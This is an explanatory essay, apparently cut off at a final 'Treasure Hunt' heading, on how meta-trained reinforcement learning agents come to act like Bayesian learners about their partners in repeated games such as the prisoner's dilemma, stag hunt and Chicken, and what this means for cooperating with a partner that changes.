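# Meta-trained agents as Bayesian learners about their partners, and what follows for cooperation when a partner changes

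## Repeated games, kinds of partner, and agents that adapt during play

A meta-trained agent is a computer program that has learned, from games against many different partners, how to adjust to a new partner during a single game. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays and receives a score, and an algorithm alters its numerical parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the partners vary from game to game and the program has a memory, the trained agent treats hostile and friendly partners differently without being told which it is facing. One explanation is that it behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner that knows at the outset how common each kind of partner is and, after every move, updates its estimate of which kind it is facing. This matters for cooperation because whether cooperating raises the agent's score depends on what the partner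 will do next, and partners can change.

### Two games

The partner, or co-player, is the other agent in a repeated game, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict with the agent's own. The standard example of such a conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own first:

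| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. In a single round, a player that cares only about its own score therefore defects, whatever it believes about its partner. Two such players each get 0, when they could each have had 1 by cooperating.

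Repetition changes this, because the partner can answer one round's move in the next. Weis and colleagues have each pair play 100 rounds. Take a player who cooperates until the other side defects and then defects for good. Two such players earn 100 points each. An unconditional defector who meets one of them takes 2 points in the first round and nothing in the other 99. Cooperation is now much the better plan against a partner of this sort, and still the worse one against an unconditional defector. (A player who knows which round is the last does better by defecting in it, and the same reasoning carried backwards can undo cooperation altogether. Weis and colleagues use the 100 rounds as an approximation to a game without a fixed end.)

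The right choice now depends on the partner, as in the stag hunt, a game that *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can each go after a hare, which one person can catch alone, or a stag, which they can only catch together.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

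If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when p is above three quarters. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either should hunt hare, although both hunters would prefer to share the stag. Skyrms also connects the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma. With slightly different payoffs and a 0.6 chance of another round, the choice between always defecting and cooperating until betrayed is exactly a stag hunt. He thinks repetition leaves the players with a problem of trust.

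### Types of partner

How much trust a partner deserves depends on which type of partner it might be. A type is a complete rule for how a partner acts after any history of play. The idea goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi in 1967. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes the history as input and returns a probability for each action. The rule can be complex and may include learning.

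The simplest type always defects, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 0 points a round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the agent did in the previous round. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 2 points in the first round and 0 in each round after that. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 2 and −1 in turn, an average of half a point a round. Steady cooperation earns 1 point a round, and the only way to do better is to defect in the last round.

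A reformed partner defects for a time and then becomes willing to cooperate. Suppose that at some round it cooperates without waiting for the agent to do so, and plays tit-for-tat from then on. The unprompted move is important because if the partner switched from always defecting to tit-for-tat without it while the agent was defecting, the partner would copy the agent's defections and its play would not reveal the change.

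Researchers have considered this kind of partner since at least 1967, when Harford and Solomon published *"Reformed sinner" and "lapsed saint" strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, whose title also names the opposite kind. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a paper on agents built from language models, describes a benchmark with similar partners. Players gather resources that represent cooperating or defecting and compare their holdings when they meet. One test partner defects at first and switches to tit-for-tat if the agent punishes it by defecting in return. Another switches to a noisy tit-for-tat, so an agent that wants to sustain cooperation with it must be more generous than strict reciprocity allows.

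A partner that reforms after punishment can be described in two ways. One is as a single type that never changes, "defect until punished, then play tit-for-tat", since a type covers every possible history. The other is as two simple types, always defect and tit-for-tat, with a partner shift between them. A partner shift is a change in the co-player's type during an episode, which is one complete game from first round to last. Albrecht and colleagues allow for both descriptions. They write that one would normally expect a player to keep a single type throughout, but that earlier experiments with human players let the type vary because people may move between several simple behaviours. The two descriptions can predict the same play, but a list of simple types that never change leaves out the reformed partner.

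### Updating on a partner's move

A prior assigns a probability to each type, and to changes of type, before the first move. A belief, or posterior, is what the prior becomes once Bayes' rule has taken account of the play so far. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a cycle: after each action by the partner, reweight every type by the probability with which it predicted that action, then plan against the reweighted types. For types that stay fixed, *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (2019) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

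belief in type θ = η × P(θ) × π(first action | θ) × π(second action | θ) × …

Here P(θ) is the prior, each π is the probability that a partner of type θ would have taken the observed action given the history up to that point, and η is the constant that makes the beliefs sum to one.

Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.8 that its partner always defects and 0.2 that it plays tit-for-tat, and that either type does the opposite of what its rule prescribes one time in ten. In the first round the partner cooperates, which an always-defector does with probability 0.1 and a tit-for-tat player with probability 0.9. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives updated beliefs of about 0.31 and 0.69. Cooperation was nine times as likely from tit-for-tat, so the odds moved by a factor of nine, from four to one against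 tit-for-tat to nine to four in its favour.

Because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, a type that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the partner does. The agent's own actions also limit what it can learn. If it defected in the previous round, tit-for-tat and always defect both prescribe defection. Both types then give the partner's next action the same probability, so seeing that action doesn't help the agent tell them apart. An agent that keeps defecting can therefore finish the game without discovering that its partner would have cooperated if the agent had too.

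### Acting on a belief

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward under a given prior. An agent following it updates its beliefs and also takes into account the value of the information its actions will produce. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) stress in *VariBAD* that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only to the extent that exploring raises its expected reward in the time it has left.

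An example with the payoffs above shows the size of the effect. Two players have just defected, 50 rounds remain, and slips no longer occur. The agent can cooperate twice and keep cooperating only if the partner cooperates in the second round. Against an always-defector, this attempt loses 2 points. Against tit-for-tat, it loses 1 point in the first round and gains 1 in each of the remaining 49, for a total of 48. If q is the agent's belief that the partner plays tit-for-tat, the attempt has an expected value of 48q − 2(1 − q), or 50q − 2. Mutual defection to the end yields 0, so the attempt is better than defecting whenever q is above 4 per cent.

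An agent that best-responds to the most likely type would defect here at any q below one half, whereas a Bayes-optimal policy weighs every type by its probability and the payoffs at stake with that type. Accounting for the payoffs does not always favour the more cooperative move. In one round of the stag hunt, if the partner has a 0.6 chance of hunting stag, hunting hare is still the better choice because it yields 3 points, while hunting stag yields an expected 2.4.

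Zintgraf and colleagues compare Bayes-optimal behaviour with posterior sampling, a common shortcut in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and acts for a while as if it were true. In their example, a goal is hidden in one of several cells of a small grid. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that knew the location from the start. An agent using posterior sampling revisits cells it has already seen and needs six episodes.

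Their framework assumes that the unknown features of the environment stay constant within a task. If a partner may change during a task, the agent needs the more general version, in which its beliefs are about a hidden state that can change over time. In both versions, exact computation is infeasible for most interesting problems, because the agent would have to plan over every belief it might come to hold.

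### Learning in the weights and adapting within an episode

Meta-training replaces that computation with practice on many problems. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network on randomly generated problems, such as slot machines with unknown odds and mazes with a hidden target. A recurrent agent's network carries an internal state from round to round, so the agent can remember what has happened. At each step, the network combines this state with the latest observation, its own last action and the reward, and produces a new state and an action.

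Duan and colleagues kept the agent's internal state while it faced the same problem and cleared it when a new problem began. They scored the agent on its total reward for each problem, including the reward from its early, poorly informed attempts. Different problems called for different behaviour, so the agent could score well only by using what it had seen to work out which problem it was in. They wrote that the distribution of training problems "reflects the prior that we would like to distill into the agent". In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) described how a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network whose activity then amounts to a second learning algorithm, which can differ from the first in arbitrary ways.

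The same method works with partners in place of mazes. Meta-training here means training across many episodes with varying partners, so that the finished agent adapts within an episode without changing its weights (the parameters that training adjusts). The training pool is the set of possible partners and how often the trainer draws each one. In the main experiment of Weis and colleagues, a learning agent spends half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed partner. Five numbers define the fixed partner, giving its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The trainer draws each number uniformly between 0 and 1. Always defect is five zeros, and tit-for-tat is a particular pattern of zeros and ones. Random draws will hit neither exactly, but they produce many partners that lean towards one or the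 other. The agent isn't told which partner it has met, and a fixed partner keeps its five numbers for all 100 rounds.

Such an agent learns at two speeds. During training, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights, so they reflect the whole run of partners. Within an episode, the weights stay fixed and only the internal state changes, round by round, in response to the current partner. After training, the weights no longer change. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) likewise describes parameters that stay fixed at test time while the hidden state adapts. Changes in the internal state are enough for a good deal of adjustment. When Weis and colleagues trained agents on the fixed partners alone and then tested them against particular strategies, the agents found the best response within the episode under both training methods.

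Once training ends, an agent is therefore itself a type, a complete rule from history to action. Its weights already determine how it will treat a partner it has not yet met if that partner defects and later starts to cooperate.

### Twenty defections, then cooperation

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found GPT-4 "rather unforgiving" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it mostly defected after the other player had defected once. The paper also notes that defection can be optimal in some conditions, such as when the number of rounds is known. We can't tell from the moves alone whether unforgiving play is a mistake or the right policy for a world in which defectors seldom reform.

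Suppose a partner defects for the first twenty rounds of a hundred-round game, then cooperates in round 21. The partner may have slipped and be about to defect again, or may be trying to win the agent's trust in order to exploit it. It may also have really reformed, in which case the remaining 79 rounds of mutual cooperation are worth a point each. What should the agent do in round 22? A trained agent's weights already determine how it will respond. Does that response come from having learned to hold twenty defections against a partner, or from how often the partners in its training pool changed their behavior?

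## The argument that meta-training produces a Bayes-optimal agent

A mathematical argument about averages explains why a trained agent's response should reflect its training pool. In the DeepMind report *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that an agent with memory, trained on randomly drawn tasks, comes to act as if it had a probabilistic model of those tasks and updated it by Bayes' rule. Nobody programs the model or the rule into the agent. The argument is easiest to follow for a network that only makes predictions.

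### Prediction

In each training episode, the training program draws a parameter θ with probability P(θ). This parameter determines the source of data, such as a coin with a particular bias or a partner of a particular type. The source then produces a sequence τ. Before each item, the network, which is never given θ, assigns a probability to every value the item could take.

The penalty is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If it gave 0.9 to the actual outcome, it loses 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, it loses 2.30. Summed over a sequence, the loss is −log π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of the network's probabilities at each step. The average over everything the program might draw is

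expected loss = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) × (−log π(τ))

The loss depends on the sequence and not on which source produced it, so we can do the sum over θ first:

expected loss = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ|θ)

The mixture, P(τ), is how often the sequence τ turns up in training, whatever its source. The expected loss is the cross-entropy between the mixture and the network's predictions, π. This equals the entropy of the mixture, which no predictor can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between P and π and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The network therefore has the lowest possible loss when π equals P.

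A predictor that matches the mixture on whole sequences also matches it at each step, where

P(next item | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(next item | θ, past)

This is the Bayesian prediction. Each source makes its own forecast, and the forecasts are weighted by the posterior.

Counting episodes shows where the posterior comes from. Take again a pool in which 80 per cent of partners always defect and 20 per cent play tit-for-tat, and either type slips one time in ten. Suppose the agent cooperates in the first round. In 1,000 episodes we expect:

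| | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Partner cooperates in round 1 | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Partner cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 | 8 | 162 | 170 |

Of the 260 partners that open with cooperation, 170 cooperate again, or 65 per cent. A network that predicts 65 per cent after this opening has an average loss of 0.645 on the second move. One that predicts 90 per cent, as if the partner were certain to play tit-for-tat, has an average loss of 0.866. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 65 per cent, which Bayes' rule also gives (0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.9). The network doesn't need to calculate the posterior, because the episodes that open with cooperation already contain the two types in the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues call such samples "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

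If the two types are equally common, 500 of every 1,000 partners open by cooperating and 410 of those cooperate again, so the best prediction after the same opening is 82 per cent. Only the sampling has changed; the network, the loss and the partner's move are the same as before. In both cases the sampling frequencies are the prior, even if the designer picked them for convenience and nobody wrote down a prior.

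The result does not depend on log loss. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) notes that under squared error, the best predictor is the average of the next item given the past. For an outcome coded as 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a 1, which is also the best prediction under log loss.

### From predictions to rewards

For an agent that acts, the reward takes the place of the log loss. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write the objective as the expected total reward, averaged over tasks that the agent cannot identify directly:

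Σ_θ P(θ) × (expected total reward of the policy on task θ)

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the same quantity when P(θ) is the prior, so this argument is shorter than the one for prediction. In the earlier example with 50 rounds left, trying to cooperate raises the average score if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above 4 per cent. A policy that tries whenever the chance is above that threshold scores more points across the pool than one that doesn't, so an agent that has reached the maximum tries too.

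Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that the two objectives correspond exactly when the agent has no exploration period in which rewards don't count. If the designers ignored the score in the first ten rounds, the best policy could test the partner in those rounds without lowering the score that counts.

Whether meta-training produces a Bayes-optimal agent also depends on what the trainer rewards. Ortega and colleagues describe a second kind of training, where the network learns to copy experts who know θ. This produces posterior sampling, the shortcut of acting on one hypothesis drawn at random from the belief. Suppose the agent in the 50-round example believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat. An expert would cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against an always-defector, so the copying network cooperates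 10 per cent of the time, while the Bayes-optimal agent always tries cooperating.

Bayes-optimal agents also maximize only average reward. At a belief of 5 per cent, trying to cooperate loses 2 points nineteen times in twenty and gains 48 points once, an average gain of half a point. A Bayes-optimal agent accepts this gamble, but a cautious one might refuse. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) showed that changing how the training experience is generated can produce risk-sensitive agents. For example, an agent becomes risk-seeking if another agent in training anticipates its plans and makes them more likely to succeed. The argument therefore needs an environment that responds to the agent's actions only as the hidden task prescribes.

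### What the agent has to remember

A network without memory responds to the latest move the same way whether one defection or twenty came before it. The best policy in these problems depends on the whole history, or on a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant to the future. One example is the belief about θ together with the agent's current observation.

The numbers of heads and tails so far are enough to predict the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, and their order makes no difference. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next toss is heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). In a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose chances of paying out are unknown, the agent needs four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each lever.

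The same reasoning works for the fixed partners in Weis and colleagues' experiment. If the agent faces only these partners, it needs to know how often the partner cooperated and defected after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and what happened in the last round. Eight counts and one outcome can therefore replace up to 99 rounds of history. The counts are not enough if the partner can change during the game.

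A recurrent network's internal state can hold such a summary. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network with 20 memory cells to predict coin tosses in sequences of ten. Its internal states, plotted in two dimensions, formed a pattern much like the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

### The first direct test

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on problems simple enough to compute the Bayes-optimal answer. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per episode. On each task, they trained ten agents from different random starting weights. The agents were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common type of recurrent network.

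Some of the tasks differed only in the prior. In one coin task every bias was equally likely, and in another, low probabilities of heads were much more common. After a first toss of heads, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next toss is 67 per cent in the first task and 29 per cent in the second. A network that had learned a general-purpose counting rule would get at least one of these wrong.

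For prediction, Mikulik and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's probabilities and the optimal ones, summed over the episode. That measure doesn't work for bandits, where several policies can be equally good, so they compared total reward instead. On both measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. The ten runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. This is strong evidence that the argument describes what training does in small problems, and the coin tasks show that the networks learn the particular prior used in training.

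They also tested whether the networks carried out the same computation as the Bayesian agents. They trained one small network to translate the LSTM's internal states into the Bayesian statistics, such as the counts for each lever, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then checked how closely each translated state matched the real one, and whether acting on the translated state gave the same results.

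Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian statistics worked well on both checks. Translating the other way was less successful. When Mikulik and colleagues put translated Bayesian statistics into the LSTM, its outputs were sometimes noticeably different. They think the LSTM keeps distinctions it doesn't need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they leave a Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may put the LSTM in two different states. If so, no translation from the counts can recover both. The method may also contribute to the mismatch, because the translation filled in only the two to four main dimensions of the LSTM's state and set the rest, which held 3 to 12 per cent of the variation, to their average values.

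The good match in the first direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because untrained networks in the bandit tasks often matched the Bayesian statistics about as closely as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large network with random weights gives almost every history its own internal state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. The match shows that the information is present, but we need the comparison of outputs to tell whether the network uses it.

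### Two conditions

Mikulik and colleagues state that the trained policy will be Bayes-optimal if the network can represent an optimal policy and training converges to one.

Memory is the most obvious limit on what a network can represent. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network given only the last few steps, performance fell sharply. Giving it the whole episode almost closed the gap on some tasks, but on others the improvement levelled off.

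For some kinds of prediction there are now bounds on how far a network can be from the ideal. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a trained network's error into the uncertainty that even a perfect Bayesian would have and a "Bayes gap" between the network and that ideal. For a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, they bound the gap, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

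m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here m is the number of features the network can learn, N is the number of training sequences, and p is the number of examples in each. The exponent depends on how smooth the problem is (α) and on its dimension (d). The first term is the error from a network too small to represent the ideal predictor, and the other two are the error from limited training data. Because the last term depends only on N, longer sequences can't fully make up for having too few of them. This makes sense for partners too, since an agent that played a thousand rounds against each of five partners would learn a lot about those five but little about how common their types are.

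A small pool of training partners also changes which prior the agent learns. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) distinguishes the intended task distribution from the finite sample used for training, and measures how much a policy loses by relying on the sample. An agent trained on a handful of partners can be optimal for them and still do badly with the population they came from.

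Wakayama and Suzuki's bound assumes that training has found the best network for its data. *Learning to Infer* (2026), which works out how many training tasks are enough for a network to choose between statistical models, also requires the error left after training to be small. Neither result establishes when training will succeed. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the solution that minimises the loss.

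This assumption is harder to satisfy for rewards than for predictions, because an acting agent sees only the histories that its own behaviour leads to, whereas a network's predictions don't affect how a coin lands. Ortega and colleagues therefore suggest starting with random actions and making them less random as training goes on.

Even so, training can get stuck. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that can't learn to cook until it finds the ingredients, but has no reason to look for them until it can cook. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), leading methods can stay at a low total reward however long they train, even on some bandit problems. Exploring lowers reward at first and raises it later only if the agent already knows how to use what it finds, so training can discourage exploration before the agent learns to benefit from it.

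Cooperation could face the same problem. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that offers to cooperate after mutual defection immediately gives up a point, and it gains only if it keeps cooperating once the partner responds. An agent that hasn't learned to keep cooperating has no reason to keep making the offer, even if doing both would be worthwhile under the prior.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the fault clearly lay with training. In its "oracle bandit", one of ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh lever pays 1 or less, but the amount shows which lever pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.3 means lever three. The best plan is to pull the eleventh lever once and then the one it identifies. A standard recurrent agent learned to pull the eleventh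 lever first but did not consistently use the information. An agent with nearly the same network, whose memory was trained to predict coming observations and rewards, found the optimal policy. The network could therefore represent the solution, but training on reward alone had failed to find it.

### Same behaviour, same computation, same behaviour elsewhere

If both conditions hold, the argument shows that the agent does as well, on average, as a Bayes-optimal policy on tasks drawn with the training frequencies. People sometimes also take it to show that the agent carries out Bayesian inference internally, and that it would still act like a Bayesian in situations unlike its training.

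The training objective depends only on the agent's actions, so the argument doesn't establish that the agent's internal computation is the same as a Bayesian agent's. A huge table listing the best action after every possible history would score as well as an agent that tracked its beliefs. Ortega and colleagues suggest that trained agents perform Bayesian updates "under the hood", but they note that training needn't make the agent's memory as compact as possible, and that runs from different starting weights can produce different internal states.

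The evidence is mixed on whether meta-trained agents represent Bayesian beliefs internally. On an ordinary two-armed bandit, Kuo and colleagues found that both their standard agent and the one trained to predict came close to the Bayes-optimal reward, but the second agent's internal states were much more like Bayesian beliefs. This difference matters less for cooperation than it might seem, because forgiving a reformed partner is a behaviour, and a prior can shape behaviour without being stored anywhere as a number.

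Behaviour outside the training distribution matters more. An agent's response to a history that never occurs in training has no effect on its expected training loss or reward. Ortega and colleagues warn that a network's response to unfamiliar combinations of input and memory depends on how well it generalises, especially in sequences longer than those it trained on. It may generalise well. Mikulik and colleagues trained their agents on 20 steps and ran them for 30, and in the examples they show, the agents continued to track the Bayes-optimal ones. Wakayama and Suzuki prove for their setting that a change in the distribution of inputs can widen the Bayes gap by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change, so a large change could still widen it a lot.

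Rare histories raise a similar problem, because the objective weights each history by how often it occurs. In the earlier pool of always-defectors and tit-for-tat players, with slips one time in ten and no partner that changes type, an agent that keeps defecting will see twenty defections followed by five cooperative moves in about one episode in a million. Mikulik and colleagues trained their bandit agents for 100 million steps, or 5 million episodes, and a run with that many episodes would contain this history about five times. Bayes' rule still gives an exact belief about such a partner, but the network gets almost no practice responding to this history.

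## Applying the argument to other agents

The argument for coins and slot machines needs no new proof to cover partners. Let θ now stand for the partner's type, or policy, instead of the bias of a coin. The training program draws θ from the pool, the agent and the partner play one game, and training pushes up

Σ_θ P(θ) × (expected total reward of the agent's policy against partner θ)

This is the same objective as before, so a policy that maximizes it is Bayes-optimal for a prior equal to the pool's frequencies. Current work still uses this objective. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies teams chasing an evader of unknown sophistication and trains one of its policies on exactly this sum, with a term for each level of evader.

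Unlike a slot machine, whose odds stay the same whatever the player does, a partner can remember the agent's moves and respond to them. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, for example, brings a reward now and also makes the partner cooperate in the next round. The agent therefore has to consider both what its moves will reveal about the partner and how they will change the partner's behaviour.

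### Planning with a belief about the partner

In interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning, the framework for this problem, the agent starts with a prior over its partner's possible policies and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. The agent's own policy takes as input its current belief and the state of the environment, such as the players' positions on a board. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no board, the history of play takes the place of the state.

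If b(θ) is the belief that the partner follows policy θ, and H is the history so far, the value of an action a is

value(a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_x π(x | H, θ) × [r(a, x) + V(next history, next belief)]

Here x is the partner's action, r(a, x) is the agent's reward for the round, and V is the value of the best action in the next round. The formula needs no separate bonus for exploring, because V already includes the benefit of what the agent learns from an action.

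In the prisoner's dilemma, V is also the only reason to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of two identical Bayesian agents that hold beliefs about each other's policies but give future rewards no weight. With the payoffs used here, such an agent would always defect, as it would in a single-round game.

The prior over partners goes back to Harsanyi, who used types to turn a game with unknown opponents into one where each kind of opponent has a known probability. Albrecht and colleagues, citing a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, mention that the idea was controversial because it assumed players knew the true distribution of types from the start. Meta-training makes this assumption easier to accept because the agent meets partners millions of times, with each type appearing at its true frequency in the training pool. Those frequencies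 may differ outside the pool.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, brought such beliefs into reinforcement learning. Their agent is uncertain about both the rules of the game and the other player's strategy, and it weighs what it could lose by trying to coordinate against the likely benefit. They tested approximate versions in a game where two players who want the same outcome each choose among three actions. Two of the matching pairs of actions earn 10 points and a third earns a safe 2, but players who aim for different 10-point pairs lose 20 on average.

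Earlier methods pushed the players towards a reward of 10 however much they lost in trying. The players got there in nearly all of 30 runs, but collected less total discounted reward than the Bayesian agents. One Bayesian version settled on a 10 in 25 runs and the other in 14. When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raised the penalty to 100 and gave the agents good information about the possible rewards, the two versions settled for the safe reward of 2 in 23 and 22 runs. An agent can therefore fail to reach the best joint outcome because, given its beliefs, it expects to lose too much reward in trying. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also warn that a prior that doesn't fit the real game can easily mislead the agent.

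### Why exact solutions are out of reach

With a short list of types, updating the belief is easy, but planning is hard. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are about a million possible sequences for the next ten rounds and about 10^60 for a hundred-round game. The best action now depends on what the agent would do after each of them. For the fixed partners in Weis and colleagues' experiment, the agent can use a few counts instead of the full history, but those counts are not enough when a partner reacts to long patterns of play.

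The belief itself can also become unmanageable. *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments* (Schwartz and Kurniawati) considers games where the agent cannot see everything its partner sees and does, so it needs a belief about the partner's history as well as its type. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. In *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2013), the difficulty is the form of the prior. A common and convenient prior treats the partner's behaviour in each state as unrelated to its behaviour in every other state, so the agent can't generalise from one state to another.

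Schwartz and Kurniawati sample possible futures during play instead of calculating them all. They acknowledge that one could train a policy against the known mixture of partners, but they avoid this because any change to the prior would require a new policy. Meta-training produces such a policy. The finished agent acts quickly, but its designers can't change its prior without retraining it.

### MeLIBA

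*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) adapts VariBAD's approach to partners. Its method, MeLIBA, uses one network to form beliefs about the partner and another to act.

The first part of the belief network, the encoder, is a recurrent network that takes the game so far as input. It describes the partner with two sets of numbers. One represents a trait that stays the same throughout the game, and the other represents a mental state that can change every round. The mental state might hold a count of how often the agent has cooperated, for example. For each number the encoder gives a mean and a variance, and the variance measures the uncertainty. At the start of every game, each mean is 0 and each variance is 1.

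The second part, the decoder, uses the trait and the mental state to predict the partner's actions from the current round to the end of the game. During training the recorded games contain the right answers. Training then raises

(expected log probability of the partner's actual future actions) − (KL divergence of the new belief from the previous round's belief)

The first term rewards useful beliefs, and the second discourages sudden changes in them. This suits a permanent trait, but it might also slow the agent's response to a partner that has changed, a possibility the paper's experiments don't test.

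Lastly, the policy network receives the state of the game with all the means and variances, and learns from reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Reward does not train the encoder, so only prediction shapes the beliefs. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) later followed the same rule for single agents in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a belief network trained on reward would come to depend on the policy's behavior at the time, and that the noise of reinforcement learning would make its beliefs unstable.

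MeLIBA's policy takes the whole belief as input because a single sample from it would hide the uncertainty. An agent that is sure its partner plays tit-for-tat and an agent that is only guessing could draw the same sample, and they would then have to act alike. A similar problem can arise when an agent blends ready-made policies. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that averages the action probabilities of four sub-policies, weighted by its belief about the opponent's type. If each sub-policy were the best reply to one type, the blend would behave like posterior sampling, trying cooperation only some of the time even when the Bayes-optimal choice was always to try it.

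### Chicken

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 1, 1 | 0, 8 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 8, 0 | −1, −1 |

The pool contains three variants of tit-for-tat. One swerves after the agent has swerved once, another after two swerves in a row, and the last after three. The trainer draws one at random for 13 rounds.

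The Bayes-optimal agent keeps swerving until its partner swerves too. This first happens in round 2, 3 or 4, depending on the partner's variant, so the agent can then tell which variant it faces. From then on it exploits the partner by going straight to earn 8 points, swerving just often enough to make the partner swerve again, and going straight once more.

If the variants look only at the agent's most recent moves, this plan earns 49 points against the partner that needs one swerve, 33 against the one that needs two and 25 against the one that needs three, an average of about 36. An agent that always waited long enough for the most demanding partner would average 28, and one that swerved every time would average 11.

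Both MeLIBA and RL², the plain recurrent agent with no separate belief network, quickly learned the Bayes-optimal behaviour. MeLIBA's representation of the partner's permanent trait differed between the three variants as soon as they began to swerve, and its representation of the partner's mental state tracked the number of swerves. A version of MeLIBA that modelled only the permanent trait failed because its decoder could not represent a partner that responds to past moves.

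An older method that gives the policy a sample from the belief did worse still. Sampling may not be the reason, because the method's decoder also ignored history, and the method improved when Zintgraf and colleagues enlarged its belief or used the reward signal to train its encoder.

The Chicken results confirm that reward alone can teach a recurrent agent to identify a partner, remember what it has learned and act on it. Chicken is an easy test, though, because the agent loses no reward by finding out which variant it faces. On the same reading of the rules, an agent told the variant in advance could not beat 49, 33 and 25 either. An agent that offers to cooperate with a partner that has been defecting does give up reward, and it has to judge whether learning the partner's response is worth the loss.

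The result also shows that an agent can adapt well to a partner without cooperating with it. Two players who always swerve get 1 point each per round. The Bayes-optimal agent earns much more by making its partner swerve and then driving straight at it. It does this because the pool contains only partners that can be exploited the same way every time.

### Treasure Hunt

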